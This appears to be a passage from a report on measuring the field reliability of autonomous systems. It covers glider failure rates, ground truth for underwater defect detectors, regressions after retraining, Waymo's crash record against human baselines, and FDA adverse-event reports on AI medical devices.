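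Both documents call for new performance indicators. DeYoung and colleagues propose indicators that include the size and age of the fleet, the number of sites and the duration of missions, but not failures or losses. Duration is a poor substitute for these because, although about two-thirds of missions last less than 40 days, that figure doesn't show how many were supposed to last longer.

Individual operators publish similar totals. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, nine US Navy gliders flew for a combined 954 days, according to IOOS's *Hurricane Glider Coordination*. A team at the University of Western Australia has completed 423 missions and 10,408 days at sea since 2009, as Pattiaratchi (2026) reports in *Ocean Gliders*. Neither source gives the number of aborted missions or lost gliders alongside these totals.

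The Australian record could be especially useful because the team has many years of experience but uses commercial gliders. Its current fleet is made up of Slocum G2s and G3s. Its 10,408 days would have produced between 100 and 170 aborts at the European rates, or about 18 critical problems at Spray's rate. A count near the Spray figure would suggest that buyers can match developers once they have enough experience or newer gliders. The team would have to list the version used on each mission to show whether experience or newer gliders had helped.

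### What to publish beside the rate

A failure rate needs to come with the definition of failure, the type of operator and the vehicle version. The European result for deep gliders could be given as "47 missions ended early for technical reasons in 4,793 days at sea; Seaglider, Slocum G1 and Slocum G2; research laboratories that bought their gliders; 2008–2012; no minimum mission length." Readers could then see why the number is not directly comparable with Spray's 49 critical problems.

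The same details matter when a manufacturer demonstrates an inspection AUV with its own engineers. A harbour authority that plans to run the vehicle with newly trained staff needs results from similar customers. The version details have to cover the software as well as the hull, because a manufacturer can replace an ML detector without visibly changing the vehicle.

A laboratory that relies on the wrong record may launch too few gliders. Based on the European figures, a laboratory needs to launch 10 deep gliders together for a 95 percent chance that at least one lasts 180 days. If Spray's rate of critical problems held for that long, three would be enough. A first-time buyer who launched three, but whose gliders failed at the European rate, would have only a 61 percent chance.

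## Measuring underwater machine perception in the field

Glider users could count aborted missions and lost vehicles because both are hard to overlook. When a detector misses a crack, the log doesn't record the miss, so someone has to establish the ground truth (what was in front of the camera) to count such errors.

People can rarely check an AUV's perception while it is still underwater. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of underwater sound links at 10 to 100 kilobits per second. At those speeds, a 500-kilobyte photograph takes between 40 seconds and nearly seven minutes to send. The checking therefore has to happen before or after the dive.

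### Four ways to establish the ground truth

The simplest way to measure how well a detector works in the field is for people to label images once the vehicle is back. They have to include images in which the detector found nothing. If they check only its alarms, they learn how many were false but not how many defects it missed.

Suppose a dive produces 100,000 images, each of a different patch of steel. The detector flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm a defect in 400. The reviewers then examine a random sample of 3,300 of the other 99,000 images and find two defects that the detector missed. Since they sampled one image in 30, the best estimate is that the detector missed 60 of 460 defects, or 13 percent. But that estimate depends on only two images, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 35 percent. Because defects are rare, measuring the miss rate precisely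 requires reviewing many images of sound steel.

The Woods Hole software that Dalpe and colleagues built for the AUV Sentry flags abnormal sensor data after a dive, so an expert on shore needs to receive only part of the data. This saves bandwidth, but an expert who never receives unflagged data can't discover what the software overlooked. Sending a small random sample of the unflagged data as well would help.

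Labels can also be wrong. One of Sentry's sensors finds hydrothermal vents by detecting sudden chemical changes, so an odd reading may mean either a vent or a broken sensor. In inspection, a reviewer looking at a photograph may be no better than the detector at recognising a worn-out anode that still looks intact.

A second way is to inspect the same structure twice. Suppose the first pass finds 40 cracks, the second finds 36, and 30 appear in both. The first pass then found 30 of the second pass's 36 cracks, or 83 percent. If its 40 cracks are also 83 percent of the total, there are about 48 cracks. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that the two passes miss cracks independently, which is doubtful if the same detector made both. If the detector always mistakes another 12 cracks for marine growth, the true total is 60 and the first pass found only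 67 percent. A second pass with a different method, such as an electromagnetic probe, would be more informative, but Omeke and colleagues note that deep-sea work with specialised ships and ROVs can cost more than $100,000 a day.

Operators can also plant targets, for example by fixing cracked and uncracked steel plates at recorded positions along the route. Reviewers can then count every miss, as in the blind trials of human inspectors. The weakness is that a crack in a clean test plate is probably easier to detect than one under ten years of barnacles.

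In shadow mode, the component runs on real input without controlling anything. A detector could process an ROV's live video while the inspector works as usual and sees none of its findings until the dive is over. Reviewers then examine every place where the two disagree, plus a random sample of places where both found nothing. This is the most useful of the four methods for a safety target because it measures the person and the machine on the same steel. But it may overstate the detector's performance, because the inspector asks the pilot for a closer look at anything suspicious, and the detector benefits from a view it might never get on an AUV.

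### Known damage in clear and cloudy water

Some tests with planted targets can be run without a ship. The Underwater Lighting and Turbidity Image Repository (ULTIR) holds hundreds of photographs of damaged specimens, taken under controlled light and turbidity (cloudiness). In *ROC-based Performance Analysis and Interpretation of Image-based Damage Diagnostic Tools*, O'Byrne, Pakrashi and colleagues used the repository to predict how well image-processing methods would find cracks and corrosion.

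O'Byrne and colleagues compared clear water with water at a turbidity of 12 NTU, and dim light (100 lux) with bright light (10,000 lux). Water looks cloudy at 6 NTU and murky at 25. They stopped at 12 because image-based methods become less and less feasible above that level, so the results don't cover the murkiest harbours.

Each photograph comes with a map of the real damage, which allows a program to score every pixel:

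detection rate = damaged pixels found / all damaged pixels

misclassification rate = (damaged pixels missed + sound pixels wrongly marked) / all pixels

The misclassification rate can mislead when the damage is small. If a crack covers 0.5 percent of a photograph, a method that marks nothing at all has a misclassification rate of only 0.5 percent. O'Byrne and colleagues therefore combined the two rates into a distance from perfect performance:

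δ = √(misclassification rate² + (1 − detection rate)²)

A perfect method has a δ of 0, and the method that marks nothing has a δ of about 1. A method that finds 80 percent of the damage and misclassifies 10 percent of all pixels gets 0.22. Most methods have an adjustable threshold for how strong a sign of damage has to be before they mark it. The team tried the whole range of thresholds on the ULTIR photographs and took the best δ in each condition as its prediction.

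Three crack methods and three corrosion methods were then run on selected images from all four conditions. On average, the predicted and actual δ differed by 0.08 for corrosion and 0.20 for cracks. For cracks, the predictions were better at ranking the combinations of method and condition than at estimating the size of the error. The combination predicted to perform worst also had the worst result.

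Even the predicted ranking of methods could lead an inspector to choose the wrong one. For cracks in bright, cloudy water, percolation had a predicted δ of 0.36, against 0.55 for Kirsch templates, an older method (lower is better). On the selected image, Kirsch templates scored 0.18 and percolation scored 0.47, the worst of the three methods. For corrosion in bright light, a colour-based method had a slightly better predicted score in both clear and cloudy water, but one based on surface texture actually did better in both.

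The crack test was also easy, since the team cut the test images out of the same ULTIR photographs it had used for the predictions. O'Byrne and colleagues argue that these pieces were too small a share of the data to affect the predictions much. That may be so, but the test images still show a controlled specimen under the same lamps, not a structure at sea. The six methods date from 1971 to 2014, before today's neural-network detectors, so their scores are of little use to someone buying a robot now. The procedure is still useful, because a manufacturer could run a current detector on the same photographs and publish how quickly its detection rate falls as the water gets cloudier.

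### A fault detector on an unfamiliar glider

Researchers can also deliberately introduce faults into a vehicle. *Verification of understanding requirements*, guidance from the ALADDIN demonstrator project published by the University of York, describes MASNet, a program that diagnoses faults in gliders from their sensor readings. The team used records of past deployments from the British Oceanographic Data Centre and data from field tests led by the National Oceanography Centre and by SOCIB, an ocean observatory in the Balearic Islands.

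MASNet is based on an anomaly detector, a neural network that learns what normal readings look like and flags readings that don't fit. The team added a classifier that identifies the fault. They trained the network to rely on features that different gliders share, so that it could recognise a fault on one glider after learning about it from another.

In July 2021, a team tested MASNet on a Slocum G2 glider off Mallorca. MASNet correctly detected the loss of a wing, which the team checked against a simple rule comparing the glider's roll while climbing and diving. It also detected a sideways lean that the team had simulated by moving weights. It correctly labelled the glider as healthy in the first days, but that result is not an independent test because the team had used the data from those days to adapt MASNet to this glider.

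MASNet performed less well at the end of the trial, when the glider was flying with several wrong ballast and trim settings at once. This never happens on normal scientific missions, and MASNet mostly classified the glider as either healthy or leaning. An operator who relied on those labels would have logged a badly adjusted glider as healthy part of the time.

The guidance lists this weakness among its limitations, noting that the program is unreliable in states that differ from its training data. It also assumes that the training and test data come from similar systems, and a trained model needs the same list of sensors wherever it is used. A good record on one fleet is therefore weak evidence about another. The guidance calls for such a record to include calibration data, the vehicle's configuration, operator logs and the start and end times of each fault, which are needed to tell a late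 alarm from a false one.

### A separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp propose a way to turn checked field results into performance estimates. They divide a component's working conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a separate record for each.

The inputs are a series of successes and failures, together with the probability that each situation applied at the time. Every situation starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, which stands for knowing almost nothing. After r real successes and s real failures, the estimates are

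success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This is a Bayesian update, in which each new result shifts the estimate less as evidence builds up. If the system assigns an 80 percent probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The framework then produces an estimate for each situation and an overall figure weighted by how often each situation occurs, much as the pmi weights errors by the operational profile.

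A hypothetical example shows what this adds to a plain average. A detector looks for worn anodes over a summer, and reviewers later check all of them.

| | Found | Missed | Estimated miss rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 588 | 12 | 2.2% | 0.003 |
| Murky water | 34 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.048 |

In the summer record, the detector missed 18 of 640 anodes, or 2.8 percent. In winter, storms stir up silt and leave half the anodes in murky water, which raises the same detector's expected miss rate to 9.4 percent. If four-fifths of the anodes are in murky water, the expected rate is 13.8 percent. These estimates are uncertain because the summer record includes only 40 anodes in murky water. That sample is consistent with a murky-water miss rate of anywhere from 7 to 29 percent, so the winter rate with half the anodes in murky water could be as low as 5 percent or as high as 16.

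Herd and colleagues tested the framework on road photographs, not underwater images. A YOLOv12 detector found 65 percent of the people in them. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of 25 percent. A count this low would be very unlikely if the detector's true rate in fog were 65 percent and the 22 people were independent cases, though several of them may have been in the same photograph. Dividing the data into situations left the overall estimate unchanged but made its stated uncertainty 21 times as large, because the plain average did not reflect how little evidence there was for rare conditions.

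The framework requires each result to be marked as a success or failure, which underwater still depends on reviewers, repeat passes or planted targets. Each result must also be labelled with the correct situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it really did. The effect was strongest because there were few real fog results to dilute the error.

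Choosing the situations is also hard. The US Navy research call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* (Navy SBIR) reports that detectors made for uniform seabeds do worse in coastal waters, where marine life creates clutter, so defining situations by turbidity alone is not enough. But three levels each of turbidity, light, current, marine life and distance make 243 situations, most of which a small operator would rarely or never meet. The framework also gives old results as much weight as new ones, which becomes a serious problem when the detector changes.

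### Retraining from mission data

The US Navy often updates the software its underwater vehicles use to recognise mines and other targets, through Project AMMO, which it runs with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). According to DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, the process has to cover monitoring a model after deployment, retrieving its data, retraining it and validating the new version before it goes back on the vehicle. Alex Campbell of DIU, quoted by the supplier Latent AI, said this work is needed because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

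The published results concern the speed of updates. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut update time by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. Domino, the main contractor, gives slightly different figures in *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*, with retraining falling from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that extends the project beyond mine countermeasures.

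A fast update is valuable only if the new model is better, but neither DIU nor Axios gives a miss rate or false alarm rate for any version. According to the trade site Verdict, a Navy commander said the project had improved target detection, but that claim is too general to check. The Navy has an obvious reason for secrecy, since an enemy would like to know which mines its vehicles miss, but that reason doesn't apply to a company inspecting wind turbines.

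Woods Hole's work on Sentry shows how retraining could go wrong, though it does not cover retraining in service. Dalpe and colleagues used historical data, and the software is not yet part of the vehicle's routine. They found that training their battery network on too many dives can teach it to treat signs of ageing as normal. An engineer who kept adding the latest dives to the training data could end up with a network that reproduces a failing battery's readings so well that it gives no warning.

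### Does a retrained detector keep its record?

An update that lowers the overall error rate can still introduce new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The new error rate equals the old one, plus the share of all cases that are negative flips, minus the share of all cases that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that change the overall error rate by the same amount, although one causes negative flips in one case in ten and the other in three in ten.

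Suppose that an old detector misses 10 of 100 cracks. The new one finds nine of those ten, which the old one would have missed at every visit, but misses five that the old one found. Total misses fall from ten to six, yet five known cracks are now missing from the inspection report, and the owner might take them for earlier false alarms. These new misses, called negative flips, are most likely when developers add new classes of object, which is a common reason for retraining.

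Pooling results from before and after an update can hide a bad update for a long time. Suppose the detector in the anode example misses 4 of the next 20 anodes in clear water after an update. The combined record gives a miss rate of only 2.7 percent, while a fresh record for the new version gives 23 percent. The fresh record is much closer to the truth, because the old detector would have missed four or more anodes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 20.

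Discarding all earlier evidence after every update is wasteful, however, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse some of it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues use the old system's failure history to support claims about a replacement believed to be better. Their method is conservative because it uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with what the assessor is prepared to defend. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews later work of this kind, some of which also depends on assuming an improvement, but a retrained detector may not be better than the one it replaces.

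*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) lists retraining among the changes that make past evidence less certain to apply. Its analysis, however, keeps the vehicle the same and changes the surroundings, so it fits an operator who moves an unchanged detector from one harbour to another better than one who installs a new version.

Counts of hits and misses apply only to the detector version that produced them, but engineers can reuse the labelled images to test a new version if the operator has kept them. They can run the new detector on those images overnight and list every negative flip, meaning a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They have to keep some images out of training for this test, because a detector usually does well on images it has learned from. The test also can't show how the new version would perform when the detector helps to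 steer, because it might have steered the vehicle somewhere else and seen different images.

New field evidence is still necessary, but frequent updates leave little time to collect it. To meet the 90/95 standard, a detector has to find 29 worn anodes in a row. A vehicle that encounters ten a week in murky water needs about three weeks to do this, but at Project AMMO's pace another version could arrive after six days. An operator could run each new version in shadow mode beside the old one until it has encountered enough anodes, then switch to it first in clear water, where rechecking is easy.

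## How self-driving cars acquired human and machine records

A car crash is much easier to record than a missed crack because it leaves a damaged vehicle, and often a police report, an insurance claim or an injured person. Long before driverless taxis existed, American police reported crashes and government agencies estimated how far people drove, so researchers already had data on human drivers to compare the taxis with. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel.

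### Where the human baseline comes from

The usual baseline is the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes divided by the miles that all vehicles drove in the same area. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, according to the public website where Waymo explains its methods. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would look almost twice as dangerous if it were compared with the first figure.

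The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates that drivers don't tell police about 32 percent of crashes with injuries and well over half of those with only property damage. Dividing the police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes reported, therefore gives an estimate of the true rate. Waymo corrects its injury baseline this way, but not its baselines for serious injuries and airbag deployments. The 32 percent is a national figure with no confidence interval, and it may not fit every city.

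The baseline also has to cover the same kinds of roads. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its driverless cars have travelled few miles, and counts only passenger vehicles. It then weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, as the harbour authority weighted clear and murky water. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

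The choice of area can matter a great deal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used whole urban areas without weighting them. The table compares the two human baselines for injury crashes, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's baseline, per million miles | IIHS baseline, per million miles |
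|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The baselines almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city during the years that IIHS studied. The baselines also cover different years, but that probably explains little of a gap this large. Waymo's figure is likely closer to the risk a person would face on the same streets. It also gives Waymo a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90 percent compared with 76 percent in the IIHS data.

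Insurance claims provide a second baseline. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, but outsiders can rarely get the data.

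Researchers can also fit ordinary cars with cameras and sensors to record every crash, including unreported ones. Several teams have built baselines from such cars. A team at the University of Michigan used human ride-hailing, which is probably the closest human equivalent of a robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues caution that alternatives to police data are often hard to obtain or cover only one period and place.

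### The crash-reporting order

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested automated cars on its public roads to report their crashes, according to Teoh and colleagues. Nationwide reporting began with NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency wanted to detect safety defects early, and comparisons with human drivers were a by-product.

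The first versions of the order covered any physical contact, however slight. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Such reports reveal small problems that police data would miss, but they make raw totals useless for comparison with human drivers.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. For a fully automated vehicle, the company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must include other crashes with property damage in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something. If another driver hits a stationary robotaxi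 and causes $800 of damage, the company usually no longer has to report the crash.

The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. The consumer advocacy organisation Consumer Reports objected that the new version dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that fail to report crashes. The amendment also makes it harder to compare crash reports over time, since their number could fall after June 2025 even if the cars don't improve.

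It may affect injury counts too. Waymo says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. But as NHTSA describes the rules, companies don't seem to have to report a low-damage crash that leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no hospital visit. Unless Waymo reports such cases anyway, its count of minor injuries since June 2025 could be slightly low. Its counts of serious injuries and airbag deployments should be unaffected.

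The order has never required companies to report their total mileage. In May 2026, after reviewing comments on the order's renewal, NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged and said that it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Requiring total mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies, though NHTSA can request mileage during an investigation. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would identify metrics for tracking the safety of automated vehicles, so a mileage requirement could be reconsidered there.

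Without mileage, researchers can't tell which company crashes more often. Teoh and colleagues counted driverless crashes that a person might have reported to police, and found 41 by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 64 by Waymo. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can cover every company that files reports. This comparison can show that intersection collisions make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human crashes. But the share would also be smaller if the fleet had as many intersection collisions as human drivers and far more crashes of other kinds.

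### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo voluntarily publishes the missing mileage. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

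| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the baseline. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at 74 percent, but it would fall below the interval in the table.

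The result for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a safer robotaxi may not be able to prevent many of them, since the driver behind also has to stop in time. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

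Earlier releases gave similar results. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo researchers reported an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes. The reduction was 82 percent at 170 million miles and again at 220 million, in the June 2026 update. Between those two releases, the estimated reduction in serious injuries rose from 92 to 94 percent, but this is weak evidence of improvement because crashes with serious injuries are few.

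### The IIHS recount

Waymo employees wrote the main studies behind these figures, so the separate IIHS analysis is especially useful. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024, and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded incidents in which a person was driving, incidents off public roads and incidents that weren't crashes, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge. That left 736.

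The three researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers had failed to report. They accepted any answer that two of them agreed on, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged that people would or might have reported 22 percent of the crashes.

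For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The judgment is subjective. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were ones that a person might have reported, and Teoh and colleagues counted them all. If they had counted only the 25 clearer cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent lower. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes coded as reportable and in 16 percent of those coded as not reportable, which suggests that the coding made sense.

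Results based on fewer crashes were much less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, but the Austin figure came from two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. Waymo's later record provides much stronger evidence on cyclists, although it counts only crashes with injuries. It includes nine such crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

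IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The results are limited by location as well as mileage. As Quartz (2026) noted, Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped, so the results don't show how they would perform on an unmapped country road.

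### Can outsiders trust the company's data?

The IIHS study still relied on Waymo for mileage data. But inflated mileage could explain the entire 68 percent difference only if Waymo had reported about three times as many miles as its cars drove. If Waymo had exaggerated by less, the real benefit would be smaller than the study found, but there would still be one.

Missing crash reports are a more realistic concern. NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise in 2024 after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The order's legal force gave the agency grounds to act, though it did not guarantee complete reports. NHTSA also compares company reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints, and a serious crash involving a car marked with a company's name would be hard to hide for long.

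Waymo links each crash in its comparison to the corresponding federal report and publishes the mileage for each city. Anyone can use these data to recalculate the rates or to challenge the analysis with a different baseline, as the San Francisco comparison above does. The data don't prove that the counts are complete.

### Is the average driver too low a bar?

The human baseline includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this safety bar far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the baseline does not make a driverless car "safe", but they consider the baseline a legitimate measure of how people actually drive.

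Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that happens now. A baseline of sober, attentive drivers would require data on their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Waymo does compare its software in simulated traffic conflicts with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger.

In the insurance study, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That is nearly as large as its advantage over all drivers, so the better safety features of newer cars explain little of the difference. The study doesn't separate attentive drivers from distracted ones.

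Waymo uses a safety case, rather than these statistics, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It later checks that decision against the crash record. A company that builds inspection AUVs would also have to rely on a safety case for its first customers, since it would have no operating record to show them.

### Deaths, empty cars and new software

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would mean 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

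At the same human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Zero would be strong evidence of an improvement, while two or three would be inconclusive. Waymo considers its mileage insufficient to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation supports the idea that the cars can prevent deaths, but it does not measure how often they are in fatal crashes.

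Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes happened with nobody in the Waymo car. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with someone inside. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the benefit.

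Empty trips also add traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel the safety benefit, but the effect depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. Waymo's cars have about 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so 100 Waymo miles reduce injury crashes if they replace more than about 18 miles driven by people.

Software changes are harder to account for because Waymo pools results from every version. It says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics and that recent miles already make up most of the total. But a cumulative figure can hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If its injury crash rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 percent.

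Waymo now drives enough to publish injury results for each quarter. Over 51 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and Waymo, at its average rate, would have about 34, so a doubling of Waymo's rate would be clear. Serious injuries would still require combining data from several quarters, because Waymo averages fewer than one serious-injury crash per quarter at its present mileage.

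### What an underwater operator lacks

The comparison was possible because government agencies had already collected data on a vast amount of human driving. IIHS could use 901,525 human crash involvements without organising a trial or asking drivers for permission. Nobody has collected data on the work of divers and ROV pilots on that scale. Insurance claims may not supply the missing data either, since the Autosub researchers found a marine insurer that had not paid for a lost AUV in two years.

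Drivers and robotaxis also share a unit of exposure, the mile. For collisions, exposure could be measured in hours underwater, since both ROVs and AUVs accumulate them. For missed defects, it has to be measured by the number of defects encountered, which a simple counter like an odometer can't record.

The third advantage is compulsory crash reporting. NHTSA's order names 106 companies, including many that would otherwise have little reason to publish their crashes, but no comparable order covers operators of inspection AUVs. Such an order need not take much time for operators with few incidents, since NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes about two hours to prepare. But even compulsory reports would omit cracks that nobody noticed.

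Underwater operators could already use IIHS's method for comparing unequal records. For each entry in an AUV's log, reviewers could ask whether an ROV crew would have reported the same event. In the REMUS log, they would probably drop most of the entries for the 133 failed first dives and keep the one for the flooded hull. Dividing the number of remaining entries by the AUV's hours underwater would give a fault rate, which an operator could compare with the rate from an ROV crew's incident reports if the crew had also recorded its hours.

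## Pooled reports on medical AI and offshore equipment

The federal order on automated cars collects crash reports but not miles driven, and the US system for medical devices has a similar gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but not counts of how often each device is used. Oil companies have pooled failure records for offshore equipment since the 1980s. They record operating time as well as failures, so they can calculate failure rates.

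### Who has to report a medical device problem

According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The professional society RAPS says the manufacturer normally has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

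Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan but a radiologist spots it in time, the hospital may not have to report anything, and the manufacturer may never hear of the miss. Doctors and patients can also report voluntarily.

The reports went into a public database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, each one names the device and its manufacturer, gives the dates of the event and the report, and classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or other. It also has a short description of what happened and room for the manufacturer's comments.

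### Few reports, mostly about a few products

For 2015 to 2019, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports on all devices but only 215 on products that are purely software. Babic and colleagues searched specifically for AI devices, including those with hardware, and matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with a set of 823 devices.

Two products account for 63 percent of these reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI, but their table doesn't support the 98 percent figure. The table groups devices by product code, and the top four codes account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 percent. Unless some devices have several codes, reports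 on AI devices may be no more concentrated than those on other devices.

A manufacturer may have many reports because it has many customers or is unusually diligent about reporting, so a high count doesn't show that its product is bad. Some of the DarioHealth cases resulted from user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitoring system called WAVE had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Without knowing how many times each product was used, nobody can tell which fails more often.

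Many reports also lack basic details. Babic and colleagues compared how often four fields were empty or marked "No information".

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

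(The paper's counts for the second row, 610 of 943, give 65 percent, not 73.) The missing locations matter most for AI, because a program trained on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. DarioHealth tried to fill some of the gaps by calling customers back, but one refused to help and another never replied.

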